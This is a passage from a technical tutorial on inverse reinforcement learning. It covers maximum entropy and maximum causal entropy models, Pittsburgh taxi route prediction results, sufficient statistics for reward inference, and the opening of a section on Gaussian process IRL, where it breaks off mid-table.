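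Equal thirds are not obviously right. Suppose paths 1 and 2 are the same road except for the last block. Most people would expect about half of all drivers to take that road, as in the action-based model, but maximum entropy predicts two thirds. Adding another trivial variation of that road would raise the figure to three quarters. The claim that maximum entropy has no unwarranted preferences therefore depends on which routes are defined as separate paths.

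Transport researchers have long known about this weakness. Tran and colleagues explain that routes that share roads also share whatever the features miss about those roads, so their errors can't be independent. Remedies include correcting the value of overlapping paths and using models that let the amount of randomness vary across the network.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on their Pittsburgh taxi data, which contained about 13,000 trips covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They discarded roughly 30 percent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and kept 7,403 of the rest for testing. To save time and limit loops, they fitted the weights to a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all possible paths.

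Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The table shows the average share of the distance on which the predicted and actual routes matched, the share of trips with at least a 90 percent match, and the average log probability of the drivers' actual routes.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
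| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy was significantly better than the other models on every measure, though the margins are modest. It matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than the fastest route did, but only 1 point more than the best action-based prediction.

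The most likely path under maximum entropy is the path with the highest return, so an ordinary planner can find it. The same planner could produce the maximum margin row and the lowest-cost row. These three rows therefore differ only because each method learned different weights, and they differ by at most 3.5 points of distance. Label bias at prediction time affects only the most likely path of the action-based model, and it makes that path less than half a point worse than the model's own lowest-cost path.

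The log probabilities show a clearer advantage. If they are natural logarithms, the drivers' actual paths were nearly three times as likely, by geometric average, under maximum entropy as under the action-based model. For the log-probability column, the table's caption refers to the test trips, but the text refers to the training trips.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from Porto, where the 2008 algorithm did much worse than the shortest route. The restriction to reasonably good paths in Pittsburgh may explain part of the difference, because it excludes wandering routes, to which the model could otherwise give too much probability.

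Better features helped more than the choice of method had. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that after they added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, the model matched 82.6 percent of the distance, and at least 90 percent of the route on 61.0 percent of trips. Models that predicted each turn directly from the current location and the destination matched about 62 percent of the distance.

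A distribution over paths can also answer questions that a single predicted route cannot. Suppose a driver has travelled from A to B and we want to know where the trip will end. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination d is proportional to

P(d) · Z(B→d) / Z(A→d),

where P(d) is the probability before the trip began and Z(B→d) is the sum of exp(return) over all paths from B to d. The backward pass already computes these sums. The ratio is high if the driver has made progress towards d and low if the trip so far would be a detour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues compared these predictions with Predestination, an earlier system that judges progress by travel time alone. Theirs were somewhat more accurate early in the trip, when the driver had completed 10 to 30 percent of it, and again at 90 percent.

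## What changes when actions have random outcomes?

On a road map, every turn leads to a known street, and the maximum entropy model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(w·f(τ)). A robot on ice may slip, and a shortcut may turn out to be flooded. The agent then chooses the action but not the outcome. For such tasks, Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to multiply the weight of each path by the transition probabilities along it:

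p(τ) ∝ exp(w·f(τ)) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

To derive this, they imagined randomly drawing the outcome of every action in every state before the agent starts. Once the outcomes are fixed, the task has no randomness and the original formula applies. Averaging over the draws then gives a distribution over paths. This average is usually impossible to compute because each draw has its own partition function, so they assumed that randomness has "a limited effect on behavior" and used one partition function for all draws.

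### A shortcut that fails half the time

Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong with a small example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. A safe route takes two moves and always ends in a reward of 1. A shortcut takes one move and ends in a reward of 1 or −100, with equal chance, so its average return is −49.5. Without discounting, the three possible paths have these probabilities:

| Path | Return | Chance of the outcome | Weight | Probability |
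|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | e | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, success | 1 | 1/2 | e/2 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, failure | −100 | 1/2 | e⁻¹⁰⁰/2 | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

Under the formula, a third of all trips take the shortcut and almost none fail. No policy can produce this result, because an agent that takes the shortcut on a third of its trips will fail on a sixth of all its trips. Lowering the reward for failure doesn't help, because the weight on failure is already almost zero.

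Halving a path's weight has the same effect as subtracting ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from its return. The 2008 formula therefore treats an agent as able to choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of 0.69, which Gleave and Toyer call a "log cost". The shortcut's reward comes one move sooner, so with enough discounting (γ below about 0.31 in this example), the formula even favours the shortcut.

The single partition function is only part of the problem. Even if we compute the average exactly, the agent's choice depends on a draw that no real agent could see in advance. In half of the draws the shortcut works, and the agent splits its trips evenly between the two routes. In the other half the shortcut fails, and the agent takes the safe route. Overall, the agent takes the shortcut with probability 1/4, and the shortcut still almost never fails when the agent takes it.

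Snoswell and colleagues, who corrected the published algorithm, also found a rigorous derivation of the 2008 formula. Let q(τ) be the product of the start and transition probabilities along a path τ. The formula gives the path distribution p that has the expert's feature expectations and is closest to q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p(τ) ln(p(τ)/q(τ)). This distribution may still change the odds of an action's outcomes, as it did for the shortcut.

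Suppose we allow only distributions that a policy can produce. Then p(τ) is q(τ) times the probabilities of the agent's actions, and q cancels:

ln(p(τ)/q(τ)) = Σₜ ln πₜ(aₜ | sₜ).

The divergence now depends only on the agent's choices. Minimising it means maximising the causal entropy, which is the average of −Σ ln πₜ(aₜ | sₜ).

### Counting only the agent's choices

Causal entropy is the summed entropy of each action, given only what the agent knows when it acts. With discounting, it is

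H_c(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ ln πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The chain rule of entropy shows how it differs from the ordinary entropy of a path. For a fixed start state and γ = 1,

H(path) = Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The first sum is the causal entropy. The second is the randomness of the environment, which an agent can increase by choosing actions with unpredictable results. If there are no features to match in the shortcut example, ordinary entropy is highest when all three paths are equally likely, so the agent takes the shortcut on two thirds of its trips. Causal entropy is highest when the agent takes each route half the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second sum "bonus entropy" and warns that it can lead policies to the most random parts of a task. When every action has only one possible outcome, the second sum is zero and the two entropies are equal.

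A third quantity, the conditional entropy of the actions given the states, is also unsuitable because it conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the shortcut example, the later states reveal which route the agent took, so the conditional entropy is zero for every policy.

### Deriving the policy

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues posed the maximum causal entropy problem:

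maximise H_c(π) over π, subject to μ(π) = μ_E,

where the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. As before, the constraint on the features gets a vector of multipliers w:

Λ(π, w) = H_c(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

The dual function g(w) is the maximum of Λ over all policies for a given w. The term w·μ_E doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy maximises the expected return w·μ(π) plus the causal entropy. This is a planning problem with a bonus for randomising, and we can solve it backwards from the last step.

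At the last step, let Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). In state s, the agent needs the probabilities π(a | s) that maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s)].

This is the problem already solved for paths, with actions in place of paths and Q(s, a) in place of the return, so the solution is again exponential:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)).

Substituting this back makes every bracket equal to V(s), so V(s) is the largest total of reward and entropy available from s. One step earlier, the agent faces the same problem, except that Q must include the expected value of the next state. This gives soft value iteration for random outcomes:

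Qₜ(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), summed over next states s′

Vₜ(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a))

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)).

The causal model uses the average of V over the next states, while the 2008 formula uses the logarithm of the average of exp(V). By Jensen's inequality, the second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever the outcomes differ in value, so the 2008 formula overvalues every gamble. It gives the shortcut a value of 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31, while the causal model gives it −49.5. Both give the safe route a value of 1. The causal probability of the shortcut is therefore about exp(−49.5 − 1) = e⁻⁵⁰·⁵, or roughly 10⁻²².

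The causal model also keeps the worst-case guarantee on log loss. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising the ordinary or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states gives no such guarantee.

### The learning loop

The remaining task is to minimise g(w). Its gradient is μ(π_w) − μ_E, where π_w is the policy that soft value iteration finds for w. Each round of learning runs the same two passes as on a road map, but the forward pass also uses T to divide each action's visits among its possible next states. The round then replaces w with w + α(μ_E − μ(π_w)), where α is the step size.

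Suppose a driver makes 20 trips, takes the shortcut twice, and fails once. A single feature marks a failure, so μ_E = 0.05. At w = 0, the model takes the shortcut half the time and fails on 25 percent of trips. With α = 10, the first update moves w to −2, where the model takes the shortcut on 27 percent of trips. The second update moves w to −2.84. The weight settles at −4.39, where the model takes the shortcut on 10 percent of trips, as the driver did.

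The 2008 formula gives a weight of only −1.85 on the same data. It matches the overall failure rate of 5 percent by putting 37 percent of trips on the shortcut, with only 14 percent of those failing. A planner using this weight would underestimate how much the driver wants to avoid failure.

### Convex in the weights but not in the policy

For any fixed policy π, Λ(π, w) is a linear function of w. The dual function g is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Gradient descent on w therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

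The original problem is not convex in π because feature expectations contain products of action probabilities from successive steps. In the earlier example, drivers can reach the bridge only by turning left at two junctions in a row. A driver who turns left with probability 1 at the first junction and 1/4 at the second crosses on a quarter of trips, and so does one with the probabilities reversed. Averaging the two policies gives a probability of 5/8 at each junction, and a driver who follows that average crosses on 39 percent of trips. The average of two policies that match the expert may therefore not match the expert.

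For a non-convex problem, the solution of the dual may fail to solve the original. Occupancy measures remove this worry. Feature expectations are linear in ρ(s, a), and the causal entropy of a stationary policy becomes

−Σ ρ(s, a) ln(ρ(s, a)/ρ(s)),

where ρ(s) is the total for state s. This function is concave, so the same problem is convex in its new variables.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, use this change of variables for large populations in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others. They prove that gradient descent on the dual converges at a guaranteed rate with a constant step size. In a simulation of spreading malware, the expert left a healthy machine alone with probability 0.61, and the learned policy with probability 0.609. They caution that the policies agree closely because the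 chosen features leave little freedom. With other features, the learned policy could match the expert's feature expectations and still behave quite differently.

### What if the expert was lucky?

Without random outcomes, matching feature expectations and maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations give the same weights. Gleave and Toyer show that this remains true with random outcomes if the outcomes in the data occur exactly as often as T predicts, but in a small sample they usually don't. The table shows the example of the driver with two shortcuts, for 20 trips with different numbers of failures.

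| Failures | μ_E | Weight from matching features | Weight from maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | falls without limit | −4.39 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −2.77 | −4.39 |

The driver made the same choices in all three cases. Maximum likelihood depends only on those choices, so it gives the same weight each time. Feature matching also depends on luck, so it infers a weaker dislike of failure when the driver fails twice.

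Ziebart and colleagues point out in their 2010 paper that the target is always attainable if the expert's expectations are also computed with the known transition probabilities. In this example, we would count each shortcut as half a failure, which gives 0.05 in all three cases.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the maximum likelihood objective is generally not convex when outcomes are random, so a computer may be unable to find the best weights efficiently. They also prove that, for feature matching with an entropy bonus and linear rewards, the excess log loss over the best weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees gave only 1/√n. The squared error in the weights, measured by how much it affects behaviour, also falls as 1/n, so making the unsquared error ten times smaller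 still takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

If actions have certain outcomes and the expert behaves as the model assumes, the excess loss for k features is about k/(2n) once the number of demonstrations, n, is large. The Pittsburgh taxi study had 22 features and roughly 1,850 training trips, which gives an excess loss of about 0.006 nats per trip. If the drivers behaved as the model assumes, more trips would hardly have improved the predictions.

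With random outcomes, a larger number replaces k because luck adds variance to the feature counts. For the driver with the shortcut, this number is 2.1 instead of 1, so feature matching needs about twice as many trips as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when outcomes are certain, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. For random outcomes, they leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute.

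*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a different approach, which estimates the expert's policy and then uses least squares to reconstruct a reward from it.

### Tasks without a fixed end

In a task of fixed length, the policy depends on the number of steps left. If the task can go on forever, the future looks the same from a given state at any time, so Q, V and π don't need a time index. Soft value iteration then starts from any guess for V and repeats the update until V stops changing.

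*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this update is a contraction when γ is below 1. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most D in every state. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γD, and taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials cannot increase it. Repeating the update therefore makes all guesses converge to the same V. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 460 sweeps.

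The discount factor also keeps the causal entropy finite. A choice among |A| actions has an entropy of at most ln |A|, so the discounted total is at most ln |A|/(1−γ). But discounting reduces the influence of later demonstrated actions on the learned weights. Gleave and Toyer show that the corresponding log-likelihood multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the hundredth action counts 37 percent as much as the first.

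In some tasks, such as keeping a network running, early rewards matter no more than later ones, so the natural goal is the average reward per step. Without discounting, the update in its standard form is no longer a contraction, and V is only defined up to a constant. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, restore the contraction by assuming that the next-state distributions of all states and actions share a common part. Subtracting this part leaves probabilities that sum to less than 1, which has the same effect as a discount factor. For linear rewards, they also prove that the dual is smooth and curved enough for gradient descent with a constant step size.

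### When episodes end early

Real demonstrations end, for example when a robot falls over or a car arrives. To fit them into an infinite task, we can imagine that the agent then stays in a final state forever and keeps collecting that state's reward. Gleave and Toyer report that implementations often stop counting rewards when an episode ends, which implicitly sets the final state's reward to zero.

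Adding the same constant to the reward of every state normally changes no decisions. But if the final state's reward is fixed at zero, the constant determines whether ending the episode is good or bad. With γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth 100 if the reward in every other state is 1 and −100 if it is −1, while stopping is worth 0. The entropy bonus makes continuing more attractive. If all rewards are zero and every state except the final one offers two actions, continuing forever is worth ln 2/(1−γ) ≈ 69.

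This bias can make a learning algorithm look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who found that a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. A learned reward function that can only output positive numbers may therefore succeed on Hopper without having learned anything from the demonstrations. It would fail on a task where the agent should finish quickly.

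One remedy is to learn the reward of the final state too. In a linear model, this takes one extra feature that equals 1 in the final state and 0 elsewhere. An episode that ends after 50 steps then has a discounted count of 0.99⁵⁰/0.01 ≈ 61 for this feature, so the data now include when episodes end. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing existing algorithms on tasks of fixed length, where the problem doesn't arise.

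### The cost of each update

Every change to the weights requires a new backward and forward pass over all states, actions and possible outcomes. In a task with 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, one pass takes about 50 million multiplications if each action can lead to any of five states, which is easy to compute. If each action can lead to any state, one pass takes 100 billion.

The number of states is usually the greater obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 10¹⁴ states, before counting the speed of each joint. The running time of some related methods grows even faster than the number of states. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) note that the running time of an earlier method for learning constraints grew with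 the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states made it eight times slower. For tasks as large as the robot arm, researchers replace the exact passes with sampling or adversarial training.

Some large tasks have enough structure for an exact solution. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic, then V is also quadratic. The algorithm can store it as a small matrix instead of a table, even though there are infinitely many states.

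Ziebart and colleagues used maximum causal entropy to learn a controller for a simulated helicopter. The five 100-step demonstrations came from an optimal hovering controller with noise added to its actions. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function makes a flight with the demonstrated features optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller had a lower cost than the demonstrations under the true cost function, and they state that it can never do worse than the demonstrations when costs are quadratic. The maximum causal entropy policy takes the best action under the learned reward plus random noise, and its expected cost matches that of the demonstrations. The final controller omits the noise, and removing noise can only reduce a quadratic cost.

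## In what sense are feature expectations sufficient statistics?

Apprenticeship learning and maximum entropy both reduce a set of demonstrations to one vector, the average feature counts μ̂_E. Two separate claims support this. The first, about value, is that a policy's feature expectations determine its return under every linear reward. This holds for any policy in any MDP, however the expert chooses actions. The second, about inference, is that once we know μ̂_E, the rest of the demonstrations give no further information about the reward weights w. This holds only under some probability models of the expert.

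The idea of a summary that loses nothing relevant comes from Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, which describes the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data". A statistic is any quantity calculated from the sample, and it is sufficient for a parameter if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about that parameter. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, shows why sufficiency matters by recounting a dispute between Fisher and the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Eddington thought the average absolute deviation was the best way to estimate the spread of a normal distribution, but Fisher showed that the average squared deviation contains all the information about the spread. Estimating the spread equally well with Eddington's statistic takes 14 percent more observations.

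### A proof for tasks with certain outcomes

The standard test for sufficiency is the factorisation theorem. A statistic T is sufficient for w if and only if we can write the probability of the data as

p(data | w) = g(T(data), w) · h(data),

where h does not depend on w. In the maximum entropy model with certain outcomes, the probability of m independent trips between the same two places is

p(τ₁, …, τ_m | w) = Π exp(w·f(τᵢ)) / Z(w) = exp( m [w·μ̂_E − ln Z(w)] ).

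The trips appear only through μ̂_E, so g is the whole expression and h is 1. This proves that the average feature counts are sufficient.

The four-route example shows why the factorisation has this consequence. Our driver made eight trips, four with a toll and two over the hill. There are 70 ways to choose the toll days and 28 ways to choose the hill days, so 1,960 different sequences of trips have these totals. These sequences are all equally likely under any given w, so once we know the totals, each has a probability of 1/1,960 whatever w is. Finding out which sequence happened therefore gives us no more information about w.

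Any method that combines this likelihood with a penalty or a prior also reaches the same answer from the averages as from the full record, provided m is known. The number of trips affects how certain the best-fitting weights are, but not their values. The hill weight of −1.10 has a standard error of about 0.82 after eight trips and 0.08 after 800.

Statisticians call models of this kind exponential families. Geyer (2009) defines them in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* as models whose log-likelihood is the dot product of a data summary and the parameters, minus a function of the parameters alone. Here the summary is the total feature counts, the parameters are w, and the function is m ln Z(w). The normal, binomial and Poisson distributions have the same form. Under some technical conditions, exponential families are the only models for continuous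 data with a sufficient statistic that stays the same length as the sample grows.

### What do the averages leave out?

Here is a second record of eight trips next to the original one.

| | plain | toll | hill | both | Average (toll, hill) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | −10.04 |
| Second record | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | −10.04 |

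The fitted weights are also the same, so the model predicts that the second driver will take the toll-free hill route on an eighth of trips. But this driver goes over the hill only when taking the toll road, perhaps because only the toll road has a safe way over.

The proof is still correct, because sufficiency is relative to a model. Fisher counted information as relevant only if it helped to estimate the parameters of the chosen model, and treated the choice of model as a separate problem. A model with one weight for tolls and one for hills has no parameter for their combination, so the combination can't affect the estimate.

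The discarded part of the data can still show that the model is wrong. Given the totals, the model makes every choice of hill days equally likely. Both hill trips fall on toll days in 6 of the 28 choices, or 21 percent, so the second record is only weak evidence against the model. With ten times as many trips in the same proportions, the chance that all 20 hill trips would fall on the 40 toll days is about one in 26 million. The averages and fitted weights would be the same as before, so someone who had kept only the averages could not detect the problem.

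### Adding a feature for the combination

Suppose the designer adds a third feature, toll × hill, which equals 1 only on the route with both a toll and a hill. The first record now has the averages (0.5, 0.25, 0.125), and the weight of the new feature is 0, since tolls and hills are independent in that record. The second record has the averages (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and no finite weights match them.

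The weights (−ln 2, −s, s) show why. The hill and product weights cancel on the route with both a toll and a hill, so raising s makes only the hill route less likely. The log-likelihood is −9.67 at s = 1, −8.51 at s = 3 and −8.34 at s = 5. It keeps rising towards −8.32 but never reaches it. The limit is a valid distribution, with probabilities of 0.5 for plain, 0.25 for toll, 0 for hill and 0.25 for both, but no finite weights produce it.

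This happens because the second record's averages lie on the boundary of the attainable set. With three features, that set is a tetrahedron with one corner for each route. The average of the product can't exceed the average for hills, and in the second record the two are equal. That puts the averages on the face that contains every corner except the hill route, and only a distribution that never uses the hill route can reach this face. By Geyer's general condition, the best weights exist if and only if there is no direction in which the likelihood keeps rising forever.

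A route can be missing from the data without causing infinite weights. The second driver never took the hill route, yet the two-feature model has finite weights because (0.5, 0.25) lies well inside the unit square. With more features, it is hard to tell by looking whether any weights are infinite. Geyer fitted a table of 128 cells, defined by seven yes-or-no variables, with a model that included products of up to three variables. In the correct fit, 16 cells have an expected count of zero and some weights are infinite. Another cell was empty in the data but has a positive expected count. The standard software returned finite weights without a warning.

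Infinite weights imply much more certainty than eight trips can justify. Geyer's remedy is a one-sided confidence interval, which bounds how far the truth could be from the limit. Even if the second driver used the hill route on 31 percent of days, there would be a 5 percent chance of not seeing it in eight trips.

Regularisation keeps the weights finite by not requiring an exact match. With a tolerance of 0.05 on each average, the second record gives the weights (0, −1.25, 0.69), and the model assigns 10 percent of trips to the hill route. Once the tolerance reaches about 0.083, the weight of the product is zero. With eight trips, the sampling error in the share of hill trips is about 0.15, so a tolerance that allows for this error gives the product zero weight, as if the pattern were due to chance. A penalty on the squared weights also keeps them finite. Dudík and colleagues show that this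 is equivalent to penalising the squared gap between the model's averages and the observed ones, instead of setting a fixed tolerance.

### Random outcomes

In the maximum causal entropy model, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If we add this up along a path with γ = 1, the result is

w·f(τ) − V(s₀) + Σₜ ( E[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ₊₁) ),

where E averages over the states to which the action could have led. Each bracket compares the value that the agent could expect after acting with the value of the state it actually reached. If outcomes are certain, the brackets are zero and the average feature counts are sufficient. Otherwise, the brackets depend on which states the agent visited, and also on w, because V does. They cancel on average over the true transition probabilities, but Gleave and Toyer warn that we can't drop them when the data are a finite sample.

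The driver with the risky shortcut took it twice in 20 trips and had one failure. Suppose a second driver also had one failure in 20 trips but took the shortcut four times. The only feature is failure, so both drivers have a feature average of 0.05, and feature matching gives both a weight of −4.39. Maximum likelihood gives −4.39 for the first driver but −2.77 for the second, who was more willing to take the risk and had better luck.

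For this model, counts of how often the expert took each action in each state are always sufficient (with separate counts for each time step if the policy changes over time). On the Pittsburgh road map, this summary would have 900,000 entries instead of 22, although most would be zero.

Under the 2008 formula, by contrast, the average feature counts are sufficient even when outcomes are random. Snoswell and colleagues write its log-likelihood as w·μ̂_E − ln Z(w) plus a term for the transition probabilities along the demonstrated paths. That term doesn't contain w, so it belongs to h in the factorisation. Both drivers therefore get the weight −1.85. But this sufficiency comes from a mistaken model, in which the agent can influence its luck. In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues suggest reducing the effect of luck by fitting the model, running the resulting policy in the MDP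 to improve the estimates of the feature expectations, and fitting again.

### Two methods that need more than averages

Even when actions have deterministic outcomes, average feature counts are not sufficient for the action-based model, in which each action's probability is exponential in the return of its best continuation. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) rewrite the model's log-likelihood as a sum over states and actions in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each term is the product of the share of the expert's decisions made in that state, the frequency of the action there, and the log-probability of that action under the model. They class the method with those that match the expert's policy rather than the expert's feature expectations.

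The three paths from A to B, where paths 1 and 2 separate only at a later junction, show the difference. Suppose paths 1 and 3 each have one traffic light and path 2 has none. Two drivers each take path 2 six times, but the first also takes path 1 twice and the second takes path 3 twice. Both meet a light on a quarter of their trips, so maximum entropy gives traffic lights a weight of −1.79 for both drivers. The action-based model gives −1.95 for the first driver and −1.79 for the second. The weights differ because this model counts every decision as evidence, and the first driver reached the later junction eight times while the second reached it only six times.

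In Ratia and colleagues' tests on a grid world and a sailing simulator, the action-based method did better than Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights, which uses only the expert's feature expectations. The extra data may not be the reason, because multiplicative weights also has a different objective, which is to maximize the guaranteed advantage over the expert.

Maximum margin planning needs the demonstrated paths themselves because Ratliff and colleagues use a loss that depends on which states the teacher visited. Suppose every wrong route among the four has a loss of 1. Six plain trips and two trips with both features have the same feature averages, (0.25, 0.25), as four plain trips, two toll trips and two hill trips. With a small penalty on the weights, maximum margin planning gives weights of (−1, −1) for the first set and (0, 0) for the second, while maximum entropy gives (−1.10,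 −1.10) for both. A loss that counts the features on which two routes differ would make the averages sufficient again, because the objective would then split by feature.

### Storing and pooling demonstrations

For the maximum entropy model on a road map, a company could keep very little. Trips with different endpoints have different partition functions, so the log-likelihood is

w·Σᵢ f(τᵢ) − Σᵢ ln Zᵢ(w).

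The roughly 1,850 training trips in Pittsburgh therefore reduce to 22 totals and a list of starting points and destinations. Several companies can combine their data by adding their totals, without sharing any routes. This gives only limited privacy, because the endpoints can be the most sensitive part of a trip, and a single trip's totals may be enough to identify its route.

The reduction is also irreversible. The designer can't calculate the average of toll × hill from the averages of toll and hill, so can't add that feature later. Testing the model requires the original trips, as does fitting one that needs the expert's individual actions. A Gaussian process method, for example, could learn the second driver's habit of combining hills with tolls from the trips, but not from the averages. A compromise is to store the averages of some products as well, chosen from the 231 pairs that 22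 features form.

Pooling several people adds the assumption that they all have the same weights. Ziebart and colleagues made this assumption when they combined the trips of 25 taxi drivers to learn a "collective utility function". Suppose the second record comes from two people who share a car. One made the four plain trips, and the other made the two toll trips and the two with both. The pooled toll weight is 0, which suggests indifference, even though one person never pays a toll and the other always does. The pooled model also assigns an eighth of trips to the hill route, which neither person has used.

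Keeping a separate average for each person, here (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), preserves the difference. Each fit then uses only four trips, and both averages lie on the boundary of the square, so regularisation becomes essential.

People may share some weights but not others. Suppose all drivers have the same hill weight, but each has a personal toll weight. A driver's number of toll trips is sufficient for the toll weight. Among records with the same number of toll trips, the probabilities don't depend on that weight, so we can use them to estimate the hill weight. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) extends this approach to people who plan ahead, such as when they decide whether to enter a market or replace a machine. Personal differences then affect the value of future states as well as the immediate reward,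 so the statistic has to account for both. The paper derives the smallest statistic that does so and proves that the method can recover some of the shared parameters.

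## How do Gaussian processes infer a reward that is not linear in the features?

The driver who goes over the hill only on the toll road has preferences that no weighted sum of toll and hill can express. A designer can add a toll × hill feature, but must first suspect that the two interact. The reward may also depend on something other than a product, such as a speed limit that matters only near police cars. Gaussian process methods don't fix the form of the dependence in advance. They assume that states with similar features tend to have similar rewards, and learn from the demonstrations which features matter for similarity.

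### Regression with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, y) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and y. A common choice is

k(x, y) = κ exp(−½ Σⱼ ηⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)²),

where κ is the variance of the function at any single point and ηⱼ sets how quickly the similarity fades as feature j changes. The corresponding length scale is 1/√ηⱼ, so a feature with a small ηⱼ has to change a lot before the function does.

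In ordinary regression, someone has measured the function at the points x₁, …, x_m, with results y and noise of variance s². The process then has a posterior mean and variance at any new point x:

mean(x) = k(x, X) (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here X is the list of measured points, K is the matrix of kernel values between them, and k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each measured point. Suppose κ and η are both 1 and the only measurement is an exact value of 1 at x = 0. At distance 1, the prediction is 0.61 with a variance of 0.63. At distance 3, the prediction is 0.01 and the variance is nearly 1, so the measurement provides almost no information there.

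In inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards are not observed, so they cannot serve as the regression targets y. Only the actions are observed, and each action depends on the rewards of all the states the agent might reach afterwards. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) therefore treats the rewards as unknowns, in a method called GPIRL.

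### Guessing the rewards at a few points

GPIRL first fixes a set of inducing points, which are feature vectors x₁, …, x_m. The unknowns are the rewards u₁, …, u_m at these points and the kernel's hyperparameters κ and η. Starting from an initial guess, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fill in the reward of every state with the posterior mean, r(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ u.
2. Run soft value iteration with these rewards to get the log-probability of every demonstrated action.
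3. Add the log-probability of u, κ and η under the prior.
4. Change u, κ and η in the direction that increases the total.

Up to a constant, the total is

ln P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ ln|K| + ln P(κ, η).

The first term is the maximum entropy likelihood, with the new reward in place of w·φ. The second penalises rewards that are improbable under the kernel, such as those that differ greatly between two nearly identical points. The third, in which |K| is the determinant of K, favours simple kernels over flexible ones.

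In step 1, Levine and colleagues treat the variance of the rewards given u as zero and use only the mean. Even if we knew u exactly, the rewards between the inducing points would still be uncertain, and the likelihood should average over that uncertainty, but the average has no closed form. They argue that the approximation is suitable because anyone predicting rewards for a new map would use the mean anyway.

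### The second driver again

The four-route example is small enough to show what the prior does. Take the second driver's eight trips, listed in the table below. Let every route be an inducing point, set κ and both values of η to 1, and keep them fixed. With n for the vector of trip counts and p for the model's probabilities, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(uᵢ), the quantity to maximise is

n·u − 8 ln Σ exp(uᵢ) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u.

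Setting its gradient to zero gives n − 8p = K⁻¹u, or

u = K(n − 8p).

The vector n − 8p gives the number of trips the driver made on each route minus the number expected under the model. Multiplying by K spreads each surplus or shortfall to similar routes. Routes that differ in one feature have a covariance of 0.61, and routes that differ in both have a covariance of 0.37. Since p depends on u, we need a computer to find the solution.

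| Route | Trips | Observed minus expected | Reward u | Share of trips | Share under a linear reward |
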